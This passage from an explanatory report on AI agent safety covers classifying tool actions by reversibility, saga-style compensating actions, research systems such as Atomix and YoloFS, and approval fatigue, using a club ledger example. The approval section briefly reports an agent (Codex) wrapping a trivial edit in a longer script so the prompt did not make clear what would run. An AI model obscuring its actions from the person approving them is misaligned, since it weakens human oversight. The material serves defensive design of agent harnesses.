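| R3 | Hard to recover, for instance because someone else must help | Paying A. Russo instead of A. Rossi |
| R4 | Irreversible | Emailing members' bank details to a stranger |

Sorting tools this way is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools. When one of them reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a more serious class.

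An edit to a file can also move down this table later. Suppose the committee sees the cash balance of 260 that Edit B produces and spends 250 on a banner. Restoring the ledger brings the balance back to the correct 170, but the club has still spent 80 more than it had. The treasurer can use the provenance record to find out who received the wrong figure, but recovering the money depends on the banner shop.

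### Compensating actions

When an action can't be undone, another action may make up for it. If the club has paid A. Rossi 120 because of Edit B, it can send the missing 90. The standard method for a series of steps is the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) credits to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step *a*<sub>*i*</sub> has a compensating action *c*<sub>*i*</sub>. If the process fails after step *k*, the system runs

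*c*<sub>*k*</sub>, *c*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>1</sub>

in that order, so it deals with the latest step first.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines undoing reversible actions with delaying irreversible ones. In its example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because the agent can cancel them, but the system holds the email until all of them have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email, though the hotel may still charge a fee.

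Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated shop orders, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. GPT-4.1 completed 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix, compared with 0% to 7% for most other methods. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. However, the researchers don't claim that Atomix checks whether an action was the right one. It starts compensating when a booking fails, but a wrong refund that goes through without an error doesn't trigger compensation.

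Systems differ on what to do with a tool that has no known compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) assumes that such a tool has no side effects. That is fine for a search tool, but if a developer forgets to register a compensation for the email tool, the system could treat the recovery as complete while a wrong email is still in someone's inbox. It is safer to refuse the action, as STRATUS does, or to treat an unknown tool as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do.

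*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that compensation gets harder when several agents are involved. If one agent books a room and another sends out invitations, cancelling the room creates a new problem for everyone invited.

### Approval fatigue and delay

Reviewing every change before it takes effect would avoid much of this repair work, but people get tired of approving changes. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Codex wrapped even a one-word replacement in a file in a longer script and asked the user to approve that.

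Saved copies don't necessarily reduce how often an agent must ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack and counted 1,904 points where an agent would have had to ask, about 1.6 per run. Skipping approval wherever a saved copy would have allowed exact restoration removed only one of these requests, because only additions to private files qualified.

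YoloFS lets the user review all the changes together at the end, when it can show what happened to the files as well as the commands. But the user may skim a long list of changes, and the real files can change before the user commits the staged ones. Suppose the agent finishes the rename on Monday, the treasurer adds T5 to the real ledger on Wednesday and then commits the agent's version on Friday. YoloFS replaces the real file with the staged copy, so T5 could disappear. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other systems. The club's harness should compare the real ledger with the version the agent started from, and merge the agent's changes into the real ledger if the two differ.

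The treasurer's attention is best saved for changes that a program can't check or that nobody can undo. The harness can check a rename against the request word for word, so it can commit a correct one immediately and keep the old version. If the agent rewrites the notes on each transaction, somebody has to read them, but that can wait until the evening. A payment to A. Russo needs a person's approval before the money leaves the account.
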